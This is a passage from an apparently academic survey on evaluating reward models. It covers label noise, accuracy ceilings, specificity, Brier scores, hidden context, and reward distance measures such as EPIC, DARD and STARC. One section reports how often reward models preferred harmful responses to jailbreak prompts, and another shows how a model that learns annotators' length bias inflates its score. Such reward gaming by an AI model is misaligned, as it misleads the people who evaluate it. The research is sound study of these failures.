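The result depends heavily on e. An observed accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 83% if e is 20%, 90% if it is 25%, and 95% if it is 28%. Under these assumptions, two independent labels on the same pair disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so we can estimate e from repeated labels, but we can't tell from the disagreement rate whether the errors are random.

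### Label errors with a pattern

Label errors are more common on close pairs, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. As an extreme case, suppose annotators always label half the pairs correctly because they are easy, but label the other half effectively at random because they are so close. A quarter of all labels are then wrong, as before.

For example, on a test with equal numbers of easy and close pairs, reward model A might be right on 98% of the easy pairs and 82% of the close ones, or 90% overall. Model B might be right on all of the easy pairs and 60% of the close ones, or 80% overall. Both would score 50% on the close pairs, because the labels there carry no information. Model A would then score 74% on the whole test and model B 75%, so the test would rank them in the wrong order. The formula for random flips would have predicted 70% for A and 65% for B.

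Label errors that favor one kind of answer distort accuracy more than random errors do. Suppose the longer answer is better in half the pairs, and annotators always choose it. In the other half, the shorter answer is better, but annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. A perfect reward model matches all the labels in the first half and 40% in the second, so it scores 70%. A model that always prefers the longer answer scores 80%, although it picks the better answer in only half the pairs.

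Since 30% of these labels are wrong, the flip formula puts the highest possible score at 70%. The length-based model scores higher because it has learned a habit of the annotators. A score above the limit for random errors is therefore a warning sign. The ceiling calculated from vote shares is 80% because it includes the habit as part of what people prefer, so it would give no such warning here.

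A model can also exceed the vote-share ceiling if the test labels come from particular people whose habits it has learned. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes something similar in medicine. Its models classified recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal, and on one dataset their accuracy exceeded the usual level of agreement between experts. A single team had labelled that dataset, and the proposed explanation is that a model can learn to replicate one team's judgment. This result is weaker evidence than exceeding the vote-share ceiling would be, because agreement between experts is usually below that ceiling.

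A suspiciously high score can have other explanations. Ushio and colleagues note that a model may have trained directly on the test set. They also describe a mismatch in an image benchmark whose creators gathered the pictures and then shrank them. Other researchers later asked people to label the shrunken versions, which are harder to recognise. The lowest possible error calculated from these later labels was higher than the error an existing model had already achieved on the original labels. Inoshita treats any score significantly above the ceiling as a warning of an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched testing procedures, and never as proof of superhuman ability.

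Testing on new annotators can distinguish some of these cases. If a reward model has learned the habits of particular labellers, its accuracy should fall on labels from other people, as it did slightly for Ouyang and colleagues. This test would not detect a preference for length that most annotators share.

### Pairs with no better answer

Some questions have several equally good answers. If a test forces annotators to choose between two of them, and they choose at random, p is 0.5 and every reward model has an expected accuracy of 50% on that pair, whether it scores the answers equally or 18 points apart. Accuracy cannot distinguish these two models, but a policy trained on the model with the 18-point gap would learn to prefer one good answer to another for no reason.

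Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, replace accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that a reward model scores the better answer higher when one is better. Specificity is the probability that it scores two answers equally when they are equally good. Exact equality is rare, so both measures use a tolerance, ε, and count a gap no larger than ε as a tie:

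discriminative ability = P(r_A > r_B + ε, given that A is better)

specificity = P(|r_A − r_B| ≤ ε, given that A and B are equally good)

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic won the men's singles, and Robert Farah and Juan Sebastián Cabal won the men's doubles. The open reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3, Cabal −15.4 and Farah −19.3. Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year, got −18.8. Two correct answers, Djokovic and Farah, were 18 points apart, while Cabal scored only 3.4 points above the incorrect answer and Farah scored 0.5 points below it.

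The full example has six correct answers and two incorrect ones, which form 12 unequal pairs (one correct answer and one incorrect) and 16 equal pairs. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1's discriminative ability was 83.3% and its specificity was 25%. Another reward model, ArmoRM, uses a much smaller scale. With a tolerance of 0.008, its discriminative ability was 58.3% (it separated 7 of the 12 unequal pairs) and its specificity was 18.7% (it tied 3 of the 16 equal pairs).

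### How a perfect ranking can be oversensitive

Low specificity does not require any ranking mistakes. Viswanathan and colleagues prove this by assuming that quality comes in whole-number levels, u, and that the reward model's score is:

r = s·u + d + η

Here s is the distance between levels, d is a constant, and η is an error specific to the answer, always smaller than s/2 in size. If A is at least one level better than B, the errors can reduce its lead by less than s, so A still scores higher. Discriminative ability is therefore 100% with no tolerance. If A and B are on the same level, their scores differ only by the difference between their errors. When the errors are spread evenly over their range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so specificity is also zero.

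For example, if s is 1 and d is 0, incorrect answers score between −0.5 and 0.5 and correct ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, but two correct answers can differ by almost a point.

A tolerance improves specificity but reduces discriminative ability. With ε measured in units of s, specificity is ε(2 − ε), and discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is 1 − ε²/2. A tolerance of 0.1 gives 19% specificity and 99.5% discriminative ability, and a tolerance of 0.5 gives 75% and 87.5%. The average of the two measures never exceeds 83.3%. Replacing the scores with levels works better. In the example, a cut-off at 0.5 changes the score of every correct answer to 1 and of every incorrect answer to 0, which makes both measures 100%.

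The proof assumes that quality comes in distinct levels and that errors are smaller than the gaps between them. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that such levels are realistic because people can perceive only a limited number of differences. Even so, two correct answers may not be equally useful. Someone who asks for a Wimbledon winner probably expects a singles champion, so it may be reasonable to prefer Djokovic to Farah, who won in doubles.

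### Several acceptable ratings

When people on average favour one of two equally useful answers, Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the preference to "rating indeterminacy", a concept from Guerdan and colleagues (2025). Rating indeterminacy occurs when an item has more than one acceptable rating and people's choice depends on their circumstances, their reading of the question or their biases.

A forced choice doesn't show whether annotators would also accept the answer they didn't choose. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators choose the short egg answer. Those 70 might consider the long one unacceptable, or all 100 might accept either answer and 70 clicked on the one that appeared first. The vote share is the same in both cases, but most people would mind receiving the long answer only in the first. Annotators could reveal the difference by marking every answer they consider acceptable.

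Letting annotators record ties also provides some of this information. Zhang and colleagues looked at MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On these pairs, a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning, almost as high as the 84% it gave on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner.

### Testing for oversensitivity

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test of this problem. Its Ties subset has 102 handwritten prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with one or more correct answers and several incorrect ones. Accuracy counts for 60% of the subset's score and requires the reward model to score every correct answer above every incorrect one. Margin counts for the other 40% and requires the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the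 highest-scoring incorrect one to be larger than the spread of scores among the correct answers.

A high overall score did not guarantee a high score on Ties. In Malik and colleagues' table, the reward model with the highest overall score (84.1) scored 81.2 on Ties, while another with an overall score of 80.5 scored 90.6 on Ties. The benchmark averages six subsets equally, so the margin part of Ties makes up only about one-fifteenth of the overall score.

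The margin rule also allows large differences among the scores of correct answers. For example, a model gets full marks if incorrect answers score 0 and correct ones score anywhere from 10 to 19. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore applied their own measures to the same prompts, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread in scores for each prompt. They also tried reward clustering, which runs the reward model four times with a few of its internal connections randomly switched off, uses the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is, and gives the same reward to answers whose scores are probably close. The table shows percentages before and after clustering.

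| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Standard Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

All four models were much better at ranking unequal answers than at recognising equal ones. Clustering raised the average of discriminative ability and specificity for every model, but lowered every standard Ties score. Under the standard accuracy rule, a single incorrect answer in the same cluster as a correct one fails the whole prompt. The specificity figures assume that all incorrect answers to a prompt are equally bad, though a near miss may be better than an absurd reply.

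Viswanathan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment to test whether oversensitivity affects training. They built preference data in which most pairs rewarded following instructions and the rest rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". When 20% of the pairs rewarded hedging, a policy trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and became worse at following instructions. A policy trained on clustered scores hedged less and kept most of its ability to follow instructions.

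They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of the four reward models, using two KL penalty strengths and three random seeds. The training algorithm compares each answer's score with the average score of its group of eight, so score differences can influence the policy even when all eight answers are equally good. Across 24 comparisons on mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks, clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 and never worsened it by that much.

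The criterion for a significant loss was lenient when runs were unstable. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average score on one mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4 after clustering because one run collapsed. With a standard deviation of 28.3, this drop did not count as significant. These experiments give some support to clustering as a training method, but they do not establish that a reward model with higher specificity will generally train a better policy.

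### Scoring a model against the spread of labels

Instead of asking only which answer a reward model favours, a tester can check how well it predicts the division of opinion. Write q for the model's Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator will prefer A. The Brier score is the average squared difference between q and the label, where the label is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a pair on which annotators prefer A with probability p, the expected score is:

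expected Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The best prediction is therefore p. On a pair with a 60–40 split, a model that predicts 60% has an expected score of 0.24, and one that predicts 95% has an expected score of 0.36. The two models have the same expected accuracy because both rank the more popular answer higher.

The second term of the formula is a floor that no model can get below, but it is easier to handle than the accuracy ceiling. It is the same for every model, so it cancels out when a tester compares two models on the same pairs, even if each pair has only one label. The floor equals half the rate at which two annotators disagree, so two labels per pair are enough to estimate it without bias. In the test set with p at 0.9 and 0.6, annotators disagree 33% of the time, so the floor is 0.165.

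Calibration is a weaker test. Suppose a model predicts a 75% chance for the more popular answer in every pair of that test set. It is perfectly calibrated because those answers win 75% of the time, but it doesn't distinguish a 90–10 split from a 60–40 split, and its Brier score of 0.188 is above the floor. Ushio and colleagues show that calibrated probabilities can also produce a badly wrong estimate of the ceiling. If the order of the answers is random, a model that always predicts 50% is calibrated too, and its predictions would give an estimated ceiling of 50%. In simulated training, calibration error is also only weakly related to regret.

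### Results on data with several labels per item

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these measures on language models acting as judges, using a test set of 1,000 response pairs with ten labels each. The table shows three versions of a judge with 9 billion parameters. Temperature scaling makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident by the same factor, without changing which response it favours. The retrained version learned from a reward based on the Brier score.

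| Version of the judge | Agreement with majority | Squared distance from vote shares | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 80.7% | 0.116 | 0.129 |
| Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Retrained | 87.1% | 0.076 | 0.088 |

Temperature scaling brought the predictions 28% closer to the vote shares without changing agreement, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the improvement. The retrained judge was better on agreement and distance but slightly worse on calibration error, so which version ranks first depends on the measure. Li and colleagues got the labels from a Gemini model they had told to play different people, so the results show that the measures can diverge, but not how well either judge would predict human disagreement.

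Accuracy also didn't show a difference between the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels. On MultiPref, their standard Bradley–Terry model matched individual annotators' choices 66.3% of the time, compared with 66.4% for their model that predicts a spread of rewards. Yet the standard model was slightly worse than chance at identifying disputed pairs.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on either vote shares or majority labels from MultiPref. On a separate benchmark of human preferences, training on vote shares gave an accuracy of 59.3% and a Brier score of 0.236, while majority labels gave 57.1% and 0.295. The model trained on majority labels was right more often than chance, but it was so overconfident that its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for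 predicting 50% for every pair.

The order reversed on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark whose test pairs are meant to have a clear winner. Majority labels gave higher accuracy there (75.9% against 71.7%) and a better Brier score (0.194 against 0.209). High confidence does little harm when the winner is rarely in doubt. Both benchmarks compare predictions with a single label per pair, so neither directly measures how far predictions are from the distribution of people's opinions.

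Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, did measure that distance, using the individual HelpSteer2 ratings. Their reward model produces many possible scores for each response, which form a distribution. They compared it with a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. For helpfulness, the reward model was closer than the baseline to the human ratings on all three measures. For correctness, it was closer on only one.

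Its predictions of disagreement were also imprecise. It predicted separate clusters of scores for 63.2% of the responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of the responses whose ratings differed by no more than one point. Some of the mismatch may come from the human distributions, which are rough estimates because each response had only a few ratings.

### The cost of more labels and what they leave open

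Ghafouri and colleagues' cost estimate implies about 50 cents per judgment, so a test set of 1,000 pairs costs $500 with one label each and $5,000 with ten. Even ten labels give only a rough estimate of how preferences split on any one pair. If the true split is 60–40, the standard error of the observed share is 15 percentage points, and reducing it to 7 would take about 50 labels.

The best way to spend a labeling budget depends on the purpose. For comparing two models' average Brier scores, 10,000 pairs with one label each are generally better than 1,000 pairs with ten, because they cover more material. Finding out which pairs divide people requires repeated labels on each pair. For training, Li and colleagues compared 50,000 pairs with one label each against 5,000 with ten, and the larger set gave better results. They also used a different training method for each set, so the number of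 pairs may not be the only reason.

A test against vote shares still depends on who voted. Inoshita defines the distribution of labels relative to a particular group of annotators, their instructions, the context and the available options, so changing any of these could change p. The distribution also includes annotators' mistakes. In the example where 60% of annotators wrongly chose the longer answer, a reward model would get the best possible Brier score by predicting exactly 60%, which would mean giving the worse answer a higher reward.

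## What comparisons leave undetermined, and how far a learned reward is from a known one

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

More labels reduce sampling error, but some reward functions remain indistinguishable however many comparisons people make. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call a reward function partially identifiable when unlimited data would narrow it down to a group of candidates but not to a single one. This ambiguity does no harm if every candidate leads to the same result, such as the same best policy.

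Suppose annotators always prefer answer A to B and B to C. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit these choices, and so do rewards of 3, 1 and 0, because noiseless choices reveal only an order. The difference matters when an action's outcome is uncertain. If a system can either get B for certain or take an even chance of A or C, B has the higher expected reward under the first set (2 against 1.5), but the gamble does under the second (1.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons are not enough to guarantee an optimal policy when chance affects outcomes.

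Noisy labels can determine a reward function more precisely than noiseless ones, but only if the noise has exactly the form the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. Under that formula, annotators would choose B over C 88% of the time with the first set of rewards and 73% of the time with the second. With enough labels on each pair, a tester could work out the reward differences from these percentages.

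Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The plain Bradley–Terry formula gives reward differences of 2.20 and 0.85. If 10% of choices are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same percentages imply differences of 2.83 and 0.96. A gamble with a 27% chance of A and a 73% chance of C is worse than B under the plain formula but better under the random-choice assumption. Comparing A with C would help show which assumption is right, since the plain formula predicts that people will choose A 95.5% of the time, while the version with random choices predicts 93.0%.

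The formula's unit of reward also depends on an assumed level of annotator consistency. If annotators became less consistent, the fitted reward differences would shrink even though the answers were as good as before.

When behaviour takes several steps, the result also depends on which pieces people compare. In the delivery game, a developer might add a bonus whenever the van gets closer to its destination and subtract it whenever the van moves away. This is a case of potential shaping, which adds the following amount to the reward for each step:

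γ · Φ(next position) − Φ(current position)

Φ gives each position a number, and γ, usually just below 1, is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Over a complete journey, the added amounts cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting position, so comparisons of complete journeys from the same start can't reveal shaping. This is harmless because shaping doesn't change which policies are best.

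Short clips reveal more because they can begin and end anywhere. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of every possible clip would determine the reward of every step that can occur. The rewards of impossible steps would remain undetermined, which could matter if the environment changed and made those steps possible. The proof assumes that people judge clips by summed reward, but regret described people's choices better in an experiment by Knox and colleagues.

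Developers can use the remaining ambiguity to choose which comparison to label next. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does this with a language model's labels, which it treats as noiseless. The method selects the comparison on which the reward functions that fit the existing labels disagree most. In the egg example, a reward for brevity and a reward for getting to the point would disagree about a long answer that gives the time at once and a short one that doesn't. The method depends on correct labels, because one wrong label could rule out the true reward.

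### Goals and errors in the same behaviour

Skalse and colleagues can recover so much from choices because they assume a rule that connects choices to rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer who sees only a person's behaviour can infer without such a rule. They describe the person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour.

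If we assume nothing about how an annotator's choices relate to her preferences, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. An annotator who always picks the longer answer may like long answers and choose what she likes. She may also like short answers and consistently choose what she likes least, or have no preference and click on the longer answer out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choice on every future comparison, so more comparisons would not distinguish them.

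Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify a person's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so "likes long answers and chooses well" is about as simple as "likes short answers and chooses badly". A reward of 1 for whatever the person does also adds very little to a program that already describes her behaviour.

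They argue that a realistic account would be longer because it has to specify many biases and their strengths. This is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. Their formal results assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need normative assumptions about what people probably want and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose the better answer more often than the worse one. Developers would still need an assumption if they asked the annotator to explain her choices, because her explanation is more behaviour, and they would have to assume that it is more reliable than the choices.

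Inference may still be possible, because people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share the assumptions needed to tell the two apart. But the labels can't supply those assumptions. If 60% of annotators choose a longer but worse answer, a tester can call this an error only with a reason other than the labels to think the shorter answer is better.

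### Two explanations for a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of labels favour the short egg answer and 40% favour the long one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the short answer a reward higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The difference is the same whether everyone is mildly unsure or 60% of people are certain the short answer is better and 40% are certain the long one is.

If each person gives one label, no analysis of that pair can separate the two cases. Two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time in both cases. The expected results show that asking the same 100 people again would separate the cases.

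| Annotators | Short both times | Long both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mildly unsure | 36 | 16 | 48 |
| 60 certain of short, 40 certain of long | 60 | 40 | 0 |

People would repeat their earlier choice 52% of the time in the first case and 100% of the time in the second. The repeat question should come late enough that they don't remember their first answer.

Two answers per person are not always enough to distinguish between populations with different preferences. If people agreed with themselves 76% of the time, half of them might be mildly unsure and the other half certain. Or 60% of people might choose the short answer 88% of the time, and the other 40% might choose it 18% of the time. Both populations produce the same split and the same self-agreement, so telling them apart would require at least a third answer from each person.

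Recording who gave each label can help even when no comparison is repeated exactly. If the people who choose the long egg answer also choose long answers about rice and pasta, they probably have a stable taste for detail. Asking whether they are beginners would also help, because the reward model could then use their experience level as an input and score the same answer differently for beginners and experienced cooks.

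The two cases call for different behaviour from a chatbot. If everyone is mildly unsure, always giving the short answer disappoints nobody very much. If there are two camps, that policy gives 40% of users the answer they don't want every time, and the chatbot might do better to ask how much detail they need.

### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and momentary lapses, so it covers both explanations of the 60–40 split.

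They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. They assume unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

Borda count, which ranks answers by average win rate, can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70%. With C's reward set at 0, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although 60% of people prefer A.

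On a test with one label per comparison and equal numbers of the three pairs, this reward model would match 66.7% of the labels. A model that ranked the answers A, B, C would match 73.3%, the highest accuracy possible. If the training data had not included C, the reward model would have scored A above B. How a reward model ranks two answers can therefore depend on which other answers people compared them with.

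B may still be a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last. But the rule gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who want A pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Low-income students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, while high-income students would rather read about something else. If 80% of users have high incomes and value the information at −1, and the other 20% value it at +10, its average value is +1.2. But 80% of labels go against it, so its learned reward is 1.39 lower than that of the alternative.

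If the low-income students valued the information at only +1, the average would be −0.6 and every label would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that comparisons can't always determine even which answer is better on average. They also show that the learned order usually matches the order of average values if hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every answer's value, as ordinary slips might.

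### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues also train reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. These models can learn the range from single labels because an answer that divides people has an unusual pattern of wins. If half of people love an answer and half hate it, it will win about half of its comparisons with both fairly good and fairly bad answers. An answer that everyone considers average would lose to most of the fairly good answers and beat most of the fairly bad ones.

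One test of the method used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other, and the reward model's input did not indicate which criterion applied. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpful half, 0.77 for the harmless half and 0.53 for both together. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop for the combined data in both versions is good evidence that the method detected the mixture, but the large difference between versions makes the individual figures hard to interpret.

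They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
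| Standard | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from the second version of the method. The improvement came from judging each response by the low end of its predicted range of scores, which penalises responses that one group of annotators would have rejected. Predicting a range did not help by itself, since the model's average scores favoured harmful responses more often than the standard model's did.

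A wide range shows that labels conflict but not why, because a model could give the same range to an answer that people disagree about and to one that individuals judge inconsistently.

### Pairs that split evenly

When annotators split evenly between two answers, the Bradley–Terry reward difference is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that this is a problem for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. They say DPO treats the two answers as having equal reward, so the policy learns nothing from the pair about which to favour.

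Giving two answers equal reward is correct if each annotator is indifferent between them, but misleading if half strongly want one and half the other, because the policy then treats a serious conflict as indifference.

The claim also holds only when the pair stands alone or all the data fit the Bradley–Terry model. If the two camps in the earlier example were equal in size, people would prefer A to B half the time, but B would get the higher reward because it always beats C. Nath and colleagues also note that the choice of pairs in a dataset can distort the reward of answers that people rarely compare.

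They also report that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of the pairs they examined in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled with the help of language models. A tie between scores is not the same as an even split between people. When each pair has one label, similar pairs with opposite labels are the only way a model can learn that a question divides people.

### Why squared error misleads

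In a simulation or a benchmark, the experimenter often knows the true reward and can compare a learned reward with it directly. The average squared difference between the two, though the most obvious measure of how close they are, can be misleading.

Suppose the true rewards of three answers are 1, 0 and −1. One reward model gives them 10, 0 and −10, and another gives them −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The first model ranks the answers perfectly but has an average squared error of 54 because its scores are ten times too large, while the second ranks them in reverse and has an error of only 0.81.

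Indirect evaluation avoids this problem, but training a policy takes a lot of computation, and a poor result has several possible causes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good result can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. A policy trained on that reward will still choose A. The mistake appears only when A becomes unavailable and the policy chooses C, the user's least preferred option.

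### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues therefore introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between two reward functions that doesn't require training a policy. The first step removes potential shaping. For a step from position s to position s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with:

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for positions and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the reward for reaching s′, it also lowers the average reward for leaving s′, so adding that average cancels the change. The other terms do the same for s and remove any constant.

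For example, suppose a game has two positions, "near" and "far", and the true reward is always 0. A developer shapes the reward with γ at 0.9 and Φ set to 10 for "near" and 0 for "far". Moving from far to near then earns 9, moving back earns −10, staying near earns −1 and staying far earns 0. For the move from far to near, the formula gives 9 − 4.95 − 4.5 + 0.45 = 0, which is the true reward.

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen collection of steps and converts it to a distance:

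EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change the correlation, so a model whose scores are ten times too large is no longer penalized.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the learned reward's best policy is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance. ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K depends on how well the chosen steps cover those the best policies take. The bound can be very loose. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of 1 or −1, regret can never exceed 200, but the bound is at least 1,600 times the distance, so even with ideal coverage it is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.125.

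Their main experiment used a maze in which a simulated object had to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways from artificial data and trained policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the measure fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, computed on steps taken by a random policy and by a mixture of random and expert policies, followed by the true reward earned by policies trained on it.

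| Reward | Distance (random) | Distance (mixture) | Earned, original maze | Earned, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical rewards | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (positions only) | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations (positions and actions) | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
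| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones in both mazes. But with steps from the random policy, Mirage looked better than any learned reward, because that policy hardly ever reached the misleading spot. With the expert's steps alone, Mirage's distance was almost zero. The mixture revealed the flaw, but a tester who doesn't know where a reward is wrong can't be sure of sampling there. In experiments with deliberately corrupted labels, EPIC can even give better scores to rewards learned from noisier data.

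### Impossible steps and DARD

EPIC's first step combines positions at random, so it requires rewards for moves that can't happen. A reward model for a household robot would have to score the robot teleporting across the room. Its training data included nothing like this, so its score is likely to be arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance). DARD keeps both steps of EPIC but averages over the positions that a model of the environment predicts random actions would lead to. One term still includes some slightly unrealistic steps because it combines predictions made from two different positions.

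They tested both measures in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, and in the other, a robot arm had to reach a target. The distances below use steps from a random policy.

| Task and learned reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, learned from numerical rewards | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Balls, learned from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
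| Arm, learned from numerical rewards | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Arm, learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward earned 9.6 in the balls task and 82.4 in the arm task. All the learned rewards in the balls task were therefore good, but EPIC placed them about as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be. In the arm task, EPIC ranked the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances for the two differed only slightly, even though they led to very different results.

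DARD needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment and assumes that the environment won't change much after testing. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby steps have almost the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison.

### STARC and its bounds on regret

Both measures can still give weight to differences that no policy can affect. Suppose a delivery company's reward depends mostly on the weather and slightly on the driver's decisions. A learned reward that captured the effect of the weather but got every decision wrong would have a small EPIC distance from the true reward, yet optimizing it would produce the worst possible driving.

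Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of measures that remove such differences. When an action can lead to several places, only its average reward affects how good a policy is. An action that pays 4 or 0 with equal probability is equivalent, for this purpose, to one that always pays 2. One STARC measure therefore starts by replacing each reward with:

average over next positions S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

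V is the total future reward that a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, would earn from a position. Subtracting and adding V removes shaping. The measure then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and calculates the distance between the two results. This distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The upper bound concerns any change of policy that the learned reward approves of. Suppose training replaces one policy with another that scores at least as well on the learned reward. The loss in true reward is then at most:

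U × (best possible true reward − worst possible true reward) × STARC distance

U is a constant for the environment. A lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant L, guarantees that some approved change of policy would lose at least that much. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, although an actual training run may never make the worst change. The proofs apply to environments with finitely many positions and actions.

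Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, in random environments with 32 positions and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC measure that calculates size and distance as the other two do. Changing those calculations raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one such change reduced EPIC's to 0.052. Because the rewards were random, the experiment doesn't show how well the measures detect the errors that reward models learn from people.

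Estimates are also less precise in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The ranking was still correct, as the distance was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for a reversed one.

### Ranking trajectories

A simpler approach is to check whether the learned reward ranks whole sequences of behaviour, or trajectories, in the right order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as:

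(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

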